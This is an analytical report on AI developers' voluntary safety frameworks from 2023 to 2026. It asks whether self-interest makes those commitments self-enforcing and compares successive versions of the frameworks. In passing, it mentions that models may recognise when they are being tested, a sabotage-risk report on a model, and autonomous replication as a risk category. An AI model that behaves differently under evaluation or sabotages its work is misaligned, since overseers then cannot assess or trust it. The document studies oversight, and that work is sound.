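# AI developers' changes to their own safety commitments, 2023 to 2026, as a test of self-enforcement

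## What frontier developers promised, and to whom

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 these companies and others have published documents, usually called safety frameworks, that name the dangerous abilities they test their models for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and say what they will do if a model has one. The companies write their own frameworks and have revised them often, and for most of the period from 2023 to 2026 no outside body could enforce them. That history offers some evidence on whether a developer will keep a costly safety promise when nobody can force it to, a question people otherwise argue from first principles.

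### How a safety framework works

The developer defines in advance a level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, and the safeguards required for a model that reaches it. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as filters against misuse or protection against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who has them run it). The developer then tests each new model. If a model reaches the threshold and the safeguards are not ready, the developer should hold the model back.

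Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows the whole sequence. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), had a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches that threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. Models well below the threshold needed only the company's baseline safeguards, called ASL-2, while a model at the threshold needed a stricter set, ASL-3.

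Anthropic's most direct test of Opus 4 was a controlled trial, described in the model's system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while other participants also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much. In its analysis, Anthropic had treated a ratio of up to 2.8 as acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more as a significant additional risk.

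On that trial alone, Opus 4 fell on the safe side of the threshold, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the danger. Results from the other tests were mixed. The model scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as evidence of dangerous ability, and 0.72 on a second, in a middle range that called for more evaluation. It did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Deloitte staff who spent three days trying to get harmful help from the model reported substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers.

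Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it called a precaution. It had not concluded that the model had passed the threshold, but it could not show that the model was safely below it. The RSP, as summarised in Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, also requires the stricter safeguards when the company has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Separate AI models monitored users' inputs and Opus 4's outputs and blocked a narrow class of exchanges related to biological weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including a requirement that two people authorise access and a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The filters added what Anthropic called moderate computing costs, and the company expected them to block some legitimate requests. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less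 capable model, at the same time with only the baseline safeguards. In the trial, Sonnet 4 raised scores by a factor of only 1.70.

Anthropic itself wrote the threshold, chose the tests, set the passing marks and weighed the conflicting results. It weighed them cautiously in this case, but a company in more of a hurry could have relied on the 2.53 figure alone.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

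Frontier developers made their first joint promises to the United States government. On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

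OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the full text, which contains eight commitments. The companies would have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do, support research on risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to those more powerful overall than any model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

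The list sets no limit on which models a company may release. A company could test a model, find something alarming, publish the finding and release the model anyway without breaking any of the commitments. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, published at the time by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, observes that the text does not explicitly say how red-teaming results should inform a decision to release. An Associated Press report, carried by PBS as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), also noted that some commitments called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

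Anthropic (2023) addressed the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to the public. The policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and dealt only with catastrophes, which it defined as events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model. It sorted models into levels based loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Under its pause commitment, Anthropic would stop training more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever it became able to build them before it could meet the safety requirements for their level.

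The policy set out when training would pause. Anthropic would test its models every three months and each time "effective compute", roughly the computing power behind a model adjusted for better training methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed to make the tests trigger early, with a sixfold margin in effective compute before the level of real concern. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test would have grown only fourfold by the next, so in principle it would trigger that test before reaching the level of concern. If a model triggered a test and the required security was not ready, training would stop while Anthropic examined the result. If the test proved too sensitive, Anthropic could write a new one, amend the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the protections existed. If the model had already passed that level,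 Anthropic would lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them.

Anthropic expected the constraints to restrict its work in practice, perhaps within a year or two. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it required its board to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who have a say in choosing the board. Anthropic stressed to the British government that it had asked for nothing in return, and its *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the RSP as a set of protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting". All of these checks are within the company or in bodies that it created. An outsider who thought that Anthropic had broken its policy could do little except complain publicly.

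OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with the Preparedness Framework, which used grades instead of levels. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), OpenAI would score each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. The categories included cyberattacks, persuasion, a model's ability to act on its own, and the same four classes of weapon that the RSP covered. OpenAI stated in the framework that it would release only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and would continue developing only those that scored high or below. It would therefore have to stop developing a model that stayed at critical after every available safeguard, which amounts to a pause commitment. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) adds that a board committee formed in May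 2024 can delay a release until its safety concerns are resolved.

By then governments wanted every leading developer to have such a document. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen organisations signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They were the seven original White House signatories, xAI, Cohere, IBM, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu.ai. MLex (2025) reported that an update in February 2025 added several more Chinese companies.

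Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Signatories would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless safeguards reduce it, explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and continue developing or deploying a model only if they judged that the remaining risk stayed below them. Their strongest commitment was, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep risks below the thresholds.

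In the Seoul text, most of the major developers promised two governments that they would stop if a model crossed a risk threshold. The force of that promise depends on who sets the threshold and who decides whether a model has crossed it, and the text leaves both to the developer. Developers should seek input on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but they judge the remaining risk themselves. They may also change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly, so a developer could raise its threshold, publish its reasons and still comply with the letter of the agreement.

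Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text provides a penalty for a breach, and governments had little recourse when a developer didn't keep a promise. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* gives an example from before the Seoul meeting. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to open their systems to testing before release. Politico reported the following April that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, which the British government kept requesting.

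Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in the same month as the Seoul summit. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts eleven companies besides Anthropic that had adopted similar frameworks by March 2026. The early frameworks also changed. OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, and by May 2026 Anthropic had reached the eighth version of its own and dropped the pause commitment.

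### Where law now backs the promises

Three sets of rules have since made parts of this voluntary system legally binding, and Williams and Freund note that all three built on the companies' frameworks.

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, notify the state of serious safety incidents, and send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A violation can cost up to a million dollars. The act does not set thresholds or specify safeguards, and a developer may amend its framework if it publishes the new text with a justification within 30 days. The state can then enforce only the amended version.

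New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on large developers, including publishing safety protocols and reporting incidents to the state within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

The European Union's AI Act imposes stronger substantive duties. Since 2 August 2025 it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since August 2026. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out concrete steps for meeting these duties. Signatories to its safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office a framework and a report on each model, but are required to publish only part of this material.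 A separate chapter covers documentation, for which the code provides a standard form. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025.

Some developers now keep a legal compliance document separate from their older safety framework. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory obligations. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the Californian and European rules, and described its Preparedness Framework as including practices "that go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). If the legal duty applies to the compliance document, any further commitments in the older framework remain as voluntary as they were in 2023.

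### The claim under test

For most of the period from 2023 to 2026, a developer's view of its own interests was the main thing that could hold it to its limits. Some of the early texts openly appeal to those interests. The White House commitments call red-teaming essential for "building successful products" and treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, which a company would want to guard anyway. A commitment is self-enforcing when each party keeps it out of self-interest, without outside punishment. One view of frontier AI holds that the promises about catastrophe are self-enforcing because a frontier developer would itself suffer from a catastrophe its models caused. On this view, the developer will keep the limits it has set for itself, so outside prohibitions add little.

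## What we should see if self-interest enforces the promises

Neither holding back a dangerous model nor weakening a safety policy is enough to show whether self-interest enforces a company's promises. A company that held a model back may have had no competitor close enough to matter, and one that weakened its policy may only have dropped a test that never measured anything. It helps to decide what each kind of event would mean before looking at any of them, which requires a more exact statement of the claim. Economists have studied self-enforcing promises for about half a century, and their definition is a good place to start.

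### Self-enforcing agreements in economics

Self-enforcement is an idea from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989), who modelled the unwritten understandings between firms and their employees, credit Robert Aumann with seeing in 1974 that one can treat an equilibrium of a game as a self-enforcing agreement. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by being the only one to change, so nobody needs to police an agreement with that property.

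In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) says that each party decides for itself whether to continue, and stops if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the present value of its expected gains from continuing (what those future gains are worth today). No outsider decides whether anyone has broken the terms, assesses the damage or imposes a penalty. Suppose a supplier could save $10,000 by shipping one bad batch, and expects $50,000 in future profit from a customer who would leave on finding out. The supplier would ship good batches even without a contract. If it expected only $5,000 in future profit, it would cheat.

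Telser (1987) restated the theory in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*. Under such an agreement, the parties judge violations themselves, and a wronged party's only remedy is to end the agreement once it discovers the violation. The chapter opens with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler should not keep a promise when doing so would be against his interest and the reasons for making it have gone.

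Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework, unilaterally. Unlike the parties to a supply deal, most of the people a catastrophe would hurt have no dealings with the company that they could break off. The claim about frontier AI therefore relies on a different penalty, the catastrophe itself, which is uncertain, may come long after the breach, and may leave no later chance to behave better.

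Environmental treaties are a closer match, because each party also adds to a danger that all of them share. Nobody can force a country to join, and members can withdraw. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two models to study these treaties. In the first, the number of signatories, the terms and the conduct of countries outside the treaty are determined jointly. In the second, countries face the same choice repeatedly and can rely only on punishments that they would not later agree to waive. In both models, when many countries share a resource, a self-enforcing treaty can do little to improve on what they would have done without one. Barrett explains that each country does even better by leaving the effort to the others. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier of AI, so a result about large numbers does not rule out self-enforcement among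 them.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, later argued that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance. The distinction matters for safety frameworks because a developer can escape a limit by rewriting the document instead of breaking the limit. Under Telser's rule, that counts as stopping. If a developer drops a limit because keeping it no longer serves its interests, the promise was not self-enforcing, even if the developer announces the change openly.

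### When a developer would keep a limit

A developer that weighs only its own interests will keep a limit when

**Δp × L + R > G**

Here Δp is how much the developer's own breach would raise the chance of a catastrophe, and L is what the developer itself would lose in that catastrophe. Multiplying them gives the developer's expected loss from the added risk. R is what the developer would lose through the reactions of customers, staff, courts and regulators to the breach. G is what it would gain by going ahead with the breach.

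The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the loss from a catastrophe (L) is $1 trillion, the gain from breaking the limit (G) is $5 billion, and the penalties from outsiders (R) are zero. If a breach would raise the chance of catastrophe (Δp) by 2 percentage points, the expected loss is $20 billion, four times the gain, so the developer keeps to the limit. The break-even point is 0.5 points. Now suppose rivals are about to release equally dangerous models, so that most of the risk will exist whatever this developer does. Δp falls to 0.2 points and the expected loss to $2 billion, so the developer breaks the limit. If lost customers, departing staff, lawsuits and fines would cost the developer another $4 billion, the total rises to $6 billion and it keeps to the limit again, but two-thirds of the deterrent now comes from outsiders rather than from the risk of catastrophe.

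The sums are realistic for one company. Investors valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $16.96 billion, so $5 billion is a little less than a month's sales. The people who decide own only part of the company. Anthropic's seven founders together held about 10% of it, worth nearly $150 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Partial ownership does not change the comparison, at least in money, because someone who owns a tenth of a company takes a tenth of both its losses and its gains.

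Δp can be small even when the overall chance of disaster is high. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Someone could hold that view and still think that one more model from one company hardly changes the odds. Anthropic made a related point to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. It warned that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks that its own approach may not fully remove (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

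A developer also has to estimate Δp, and may get it wrong. Anthropic told investors that its models may recognise when it is testing them, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to the Reuters reporters Wang and Soni, who reviewed the prospectus before the public filing. If a breach would add 2 points of risk but the developer believes it would add 0.2, the developer will break a limit that it was in its interest to keep.

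The gain from going ahead may be much larger than a month's sales. In the filing, Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI. In invented figures, if holding back added a one-in-ten chance of losing a trillion-dollar business to a competitor, G would be $100 billion. With R at zero, the limit would then hold only if Δp were above 10 points.

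Outsiders can also push a company away from caution. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said that he had directed federal agencies to stop using the models, and the company warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases, as Nolan recounts. The limit concerned how a model is used, not its dangerous abilities, but the dispute shows that keeping a limit can hurt a company financially, as breaking one can. The penalty for breaking a limit can be small. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.02% of the hypothetical $5 billion gain.

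Economists would still call a promise self-enforcing if R consisted only of customers and staff leaving, because that remedy enforces Telser's agreements. His definition excludes enforcement by outside parties such as courts and regulators. The claim about catastrophe is narrower than his definition because it holds that the developer's own stake in avoiding disaster is enough to enforce the promise, which requires Δp × L to exceed G without R.

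### Three versions of the claim

People who expect self-interest to hold developers to their limits may have quite different behaviours in mind. In the *unconditional* version, a developer keeps its limits whatever others do, so it must believe that its own model would add substantially to the danger even after rivals have released theirs. Only this version would make outside prohibitions nearly redundant.

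In the *rival-dependent* version, a developer keeps its limits only while its rivals keep theirs. Once rivals go ahead without limits, much of the danger exists whatever the developer does, so Δp falls, as in the example. This version is the closest of the three to Telser's agreements, because each company responds to a breach by no longer keeping its own side. It works only if companies can detect one another's breaches, which is hard when each runs its tests in private. A rival clause writes this dependence on rivals into a framework by letting a developer lower its safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without comparable ones.

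On the *evidence-dependent* version, a developer keeps its limits only after a real accident or attack has shown the danger, and a worrying test score is not enough. Until then, it underestimates Δp. Such a developer gives up the early warning that safety frameworks exist to provide. Waiting for an accident also offers no protection against a catastrophe that happens without a smaller accident first.

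| Version | Counts for it | Counts against it | Counts neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | The developer holds back a model that is over its threshold, at real cost, while a rival sells a comparable one. | It releases such a model without the promised safeguards, or drops a limit that is about to bind. | No model has reached the threshold. The safeguards were ready and cheap. A better test replaced a faulty one. |
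| Rival-dependent | The developer keeps a costly limit while rivals keep theirs, and drops it soon after one of them goes ahead. | It keeps the limit at real cost after rivals have gone ahead, or breaks it while they still comply. | No rival has a comparable model. All developers change course together because of a new law. |
| Evidence-dependent | The developer lets a limit slip before any accident, and pauses or tightens its rules after one. | It holds back at real cost on test results alone, or carries on unchanged after a serious accident. | No accident has happened and no model has reached the threshold. A government forced the change after an accident. |

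All three versions predict that a developer will hold back when its rivals are also holding back and an accident has just happened. Restraint in those conditions is therefore not evidence for one version over another, although a breach would be evidence against all three. The versions differ most when a rival has already gone ahead and nothing has yet gone wrong, because only the unconditional version predicts restraint then. Such cases are more useful for comparing the versions than a long list of promises kept in easier conditions.

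A promise is easiest to keep when it depends on a threshold that no model has reached. A developer that promised to pause if a model crossed a threshold, and whose models have all stayed below it, has kept its word in the same sense that an official whom nobody has tried to bribe has stayed honest. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, makes a similar point about Anthropic's legal pledge to pursue the public benefit. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, she says the real test comes when that benefit becomes costly. Because developers set their own thresholds, models may stay below them for a long time because the models are safe or because the thresholds are high. Outsiders who cannot see how close the models came cannot tell which.

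How much a developer loses by keeping a limit matters for the same reason. Even a developer that cares very little about catastrophe will keep a limit if it loses almost nothing by doing so. The informative cases are therefore those of costly restraint, meaning a delay, restriction or refusal by which the developer could expect to lose revenue, customers or technical lead. The size of the loss is not always obvious. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by "at least six weeks", but a company could lose a great deal or very little from a delay of that length, depending on how close its rivals are. The date of a decision also matters, because restraint after January 2026 may be partly due to California's law.

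### The argument that the market rewards safety

The best defence of self-interest as a force for safety is Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market-like forces push the others to copy it. His main example is recruitment. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. When such candidates accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Amodei compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it works through many separate decisions, which he thinks is why people underestimate it.

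If he is right, two terms of the inequality are larger than they look. Recruits and customers who prefer a careful company raise R for a careless one. If rivals copy a leading developer, its breach would loosen their limits as well as its own, so Δp includes the added risk from their models too. This partly answers the worry that one company's restraint makes no difference.

The evidence for the mechanism is thin, though. Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies that copied them, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. The spread of safety frameworks fits his account, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within about eight months of Anthropic's and others followed. But governments were pressing for the same documents by the spring of 2024, so recruits and customers may have had little to do with it. Mowshowitz adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic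 have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, which could mislead other companies about how much recruits care.

The Race to the Top could work well for reports and evaluations but still fail for pauses in training. A recruit can see whether a company publishes its safety tests, and a rival can copy that practice with some staff time. A decision not to train a model is much harder to see from outside, and a rival that copied it would give up far more.

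Amodei does not present it as sufficient. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and he concedes that a company does most to improve other companies' practices when it leads, but that its lead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission, a claim that can be checked against particular cases. He also writes, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he disagrees that legal liability alone would ensure safety.

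Amodei had already called for a mix of voluntary action by companies and binding government action on everyone in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Lawfare reads him as reserving government action for market failures, such as collective action problems, in which all developers would be better off if everyone held back but none gains by holding back alone. The best-known advocate of the mechanism thus does not share the view that outside rules add little. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and therefore doubts that the industry should police itself.

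Anthropic was more optimistic in front of investors. According to Wang and Soni, it stated in its prospectus that building reliable, trustworthy and secure AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it". It also said there that the returns on its safety investments are unclear, and that safety work is "resource-intensive" and competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. It did not disclose what it spends on safety research, though it said separately that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research in a sample week in July. Companies routinely fill prospectuses with warnings, so one shouldn't read too much into the cautious passages. Still, the company gave no figures to support its stated belief that the market will reward this work.

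### How much of the harm the developer would bear

Customers will pay for a model that does not leak their data or wreck their files, but they have much less reason to pay for one that is harder to use against strangers. The promises about catastrophe exist largely to protect those strangers. The inequality also leaves out harm to them, because L counts only the developer's own loss. A company cannot lose more than everything it has, so other people bear any damage beyond that.

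CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole insurance industry, may have the capacity to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. To extend the invented example, suppose a catastrophe would cost the world $20 trillion, including the developer's own $1 trillion loss. With Δp at 0.2 points and R at zero, a breach costs the developer $2 billion in expectation and the world $40 billion. The developer stands to gain $5 billion, so it goes ahead, although the expected harm is eight times its gain. It may have even less at stake in a smaller disaster, since a company that caused a few hundred billion dollars in damage might survive with much of its value intact.

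The same reasoning applies to the climate and to biological diversity. FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, observes that one would expect countries pursuing their own interests to protect them too little. It also notes that countries that could all gain from cooperating have a reason to invent institutions that make it easier, and that they had negotiated more than 140 environmental agreements. In AI, too, the objection applies to relying on each company's separate calculation. It doesn't rule out agreements that developers or governments reach together.

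Liability narrows the gap by making a company pay for harm to others, but only up to what the company can pay. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but insufficient on its own, because "The incentives do not line up."

Defenders of self-interest can reply that if AI killed everyone, the people running the company would die too, so $1 trillion would be a poor measure of what they stood to lose. This reply is strong when the risk is extinction, but much weaker when it is an engineered epidemic or an attack on a power grid, which a company's leaders could reasonably expect to survive. Even for extinction, a leader who thinks rivals would cause it anyway will estimate Δp as close to zero.

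Leaders may also care about strangers for the strangers' own sake. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that pledges to balance its shareholders' interests against the public good, although experts told Boston 25 News that it has wide leeway in deciding how to measure that good. A developer that counts the world's losses as well as its own may keep limits it would drop if it considered only its own. Outsiders can't easily tell this restraint from self-interest, and it may end when those leaders leave.

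## Comparing successive versions of a safety framework

To find which limits a developer has dropped or softened, a reader has to compare the old safety framework with the new one, commitment by commitment. This takes careful reading rather than research, and anyone can do it because the texts are public.

### How to make the comparison

Comparing two versions requires full copies of both and, if the company has published one, a redline, which marks every insertion and deletion. On a page last updated in May 2026, Anthropic listed every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) from 1.0 to 3.3, but included redlines only for 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. The two big rewrites, 2.0 and 3.0, had none, though a redline would help little with them because most of a rewritten document is new.

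The next step is to list each duty in the old text (who must do what, by when, and what follows if they fail) and then look for it in the new one. It is best to start from the old version, because a deleted duty leaves no trace in its successor. A second pass in the other direction picks up duties that the company has added. Most differences fall into one of six classes:

- A raised threshold, so that a model must be more dangerous before the duty applies.
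- A lowered safeguard, so that the company must do less once the duty applies.
- A removed risk category, so that the company no longer promises to test for a danger or to act on it.
- A duty turned into an aim, often by changing "will" to "may" or by adding "where feasible" or "if we deem it warranted".
- A longer interval between tests.
- A tightening, which is any of these in reverse or a new duty.

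Some changes belong to two classes, and some loosen one part of a duty while tightening another. Counting changes shows little, because a longer testing interval and a deleted pause commitment would each add one to the total.

Companies publish their own lists of changes, which often give reasons that the frameworks leave out. But the company decides what goes on the list and how to describe it. OpenAI calls the twelve items in the change log of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) "key changes", so it does not claim that the log is complete. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warns readers not to rely on the log.

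### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to May 2025

Anthropic replaced version 1.0 of its RSP with version 2.0 in October 2024. Its announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, described the rewrite as the result of a year spent applying the first version.

Anthropic also reviewed its compliance with version 1.0 and reported four shortfalls. It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It changed the tasks in its test of model autonomy without first amending the policy, though an ambiguous passage might have required an amendment. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one field, the tests were not designed to trigger at version 1.0's sixfold margin before the level of concern. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk.

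In Version 2.0, Anthropic responded to the late tests by extending the interval to six months. It argued that the extra days had improved the tests and that a longer interval would prevent rushed work. That is a good reason for some slack, but a two-week grace period would have covered a three-day overrun. Fourfold growth in effective compute still triggers a test in the later versions, so the longer interval matters mostly for models that improve through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or better prompting. Such improvements were becoming more important. OpenAI observed in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

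Anthropic also dropped the sixfold margin, saying that it could not yet predict such margins with confidence. By version 2.2 it was promising only informal forecasts of how a model would do by the next round of tests. This may be more honest than promising a margin nobody could calculate, but outsiders can no longer check whether the company has left a large enough margin.

Comparing version 1.0 directly with version 2.2 shows larger changes, most of which probably date from the 2.0 rewrite, since Anthropic described both later updates as minor. One concerns theft of model weights. In 2023, Anthropic promised that at ASL-3 it would make theft unlikely for attackers without a state behind them and impossible for states "without significant expense". The ASL-3 standard in version 2.2 does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company. Anthropic reasoned that further testing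 should confirm that a model at this level would not add much to such attackers' ability to do harm. That reasoning addresses the risk that a state would use the model for its own weapons, but not the risk that it would pass the weights on or lose them.

Anthropic also lowered its standard for release. In 2023, it committed not to deploy an ASL-3 model until thorough red-teaming found no risk of catastrophe. Under version 2.2, red-teaming had to show that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to be able to consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. The new standard was still demanding, and no test could have literally met the 2023 one.

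Anthropic removed cyberattacks from its firm commitments. Its 2023 definition of an ASL-3 model covered any model that substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe, and the company named cyber threats as an example. By version 2.2, it had moved cyber operations to a list of abilities under "ongoing assessment". It promised to test for these abilities but set no threshold and required no safeguards. It said the right threshold was unclear and that the same abilities might help defenders.

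Anthropic also changed a deadline. In version 1.0, it promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. In version 2.2, it promised to add any further thresholds to the policy "in parallel with" upgrading a model's safeguards, so it could train a model at one level before defining the next.

The later policy is stricter in its procedures. Anthropic must either write a report arguing that a model is safely below each threshold or treat the model as though it had crossed that threshold, as the company did with Claude Opus 4. A second report must show that the safeguards meet the standard, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the reports and the decision before the company goes ahead. But the policy puts less weight on pausing than the 2023 text did. When the full safeguards are not ready, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy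 may approve quicker interim measures that they judge equally protective.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, took effect on 31 March 2025. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the threshold for AI research in two, one for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher and one for a model that could dramatically speed up progress. Both changes specify in more detail which capabilities would require safeguards beyond ASL-3, so they count as tightenings, though a split can hide a loosening if the lower threshold carries weaker safeguards than the old one did. The lower threshold later had some practical effect. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that confidently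 ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 changed one footnote about the ASL-3 security standard. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control from the threats it covered. The new footnote excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer required protection against the employees best placed to steal the weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Opus 4 under that standard.

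Anthropic called the change minor and said it would keep strengthening its protection against insiders as it prepared for higher levels. It had controls that would hinder such an insider, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, but it no longer had to show that those controls would stop one. Narrowing a safeguard just before it applies counts against the unconditional version of the claim, in which a developer keeps its limits whatever others do. How much it counts depends on whether Anthropic could have met the old standard by 22 May, which is not clear from the texts. Later versions, from 3.0 in February 2026 to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, belong with promises that depend on what rivals do.

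### OpenAI's rewrite of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four risk categories. The 2025 version kept cyberattacks, narrowed the weapons category to biological and chemical ones, and replaced "model autonomy" with AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new list of research categories, which it would study without setting thresholds. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and that fissile material is hard to get. Mowshowitz, who disliked much of the rewrite, accepted this change. He objected to the same treatment for autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive and copy itself without help, because he thought it was arriving quickly.

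OpenAI's rewritten framework dropped persuasion from both lists. Under the old framework, a model was at the high level if it could persuade people about as well as "a country-wide change agent", and at the critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In January 2025, about three months before the rewrite, OpenAI rated a new model medium for persuasion, one level below high, in its *o3-mini System Card*.

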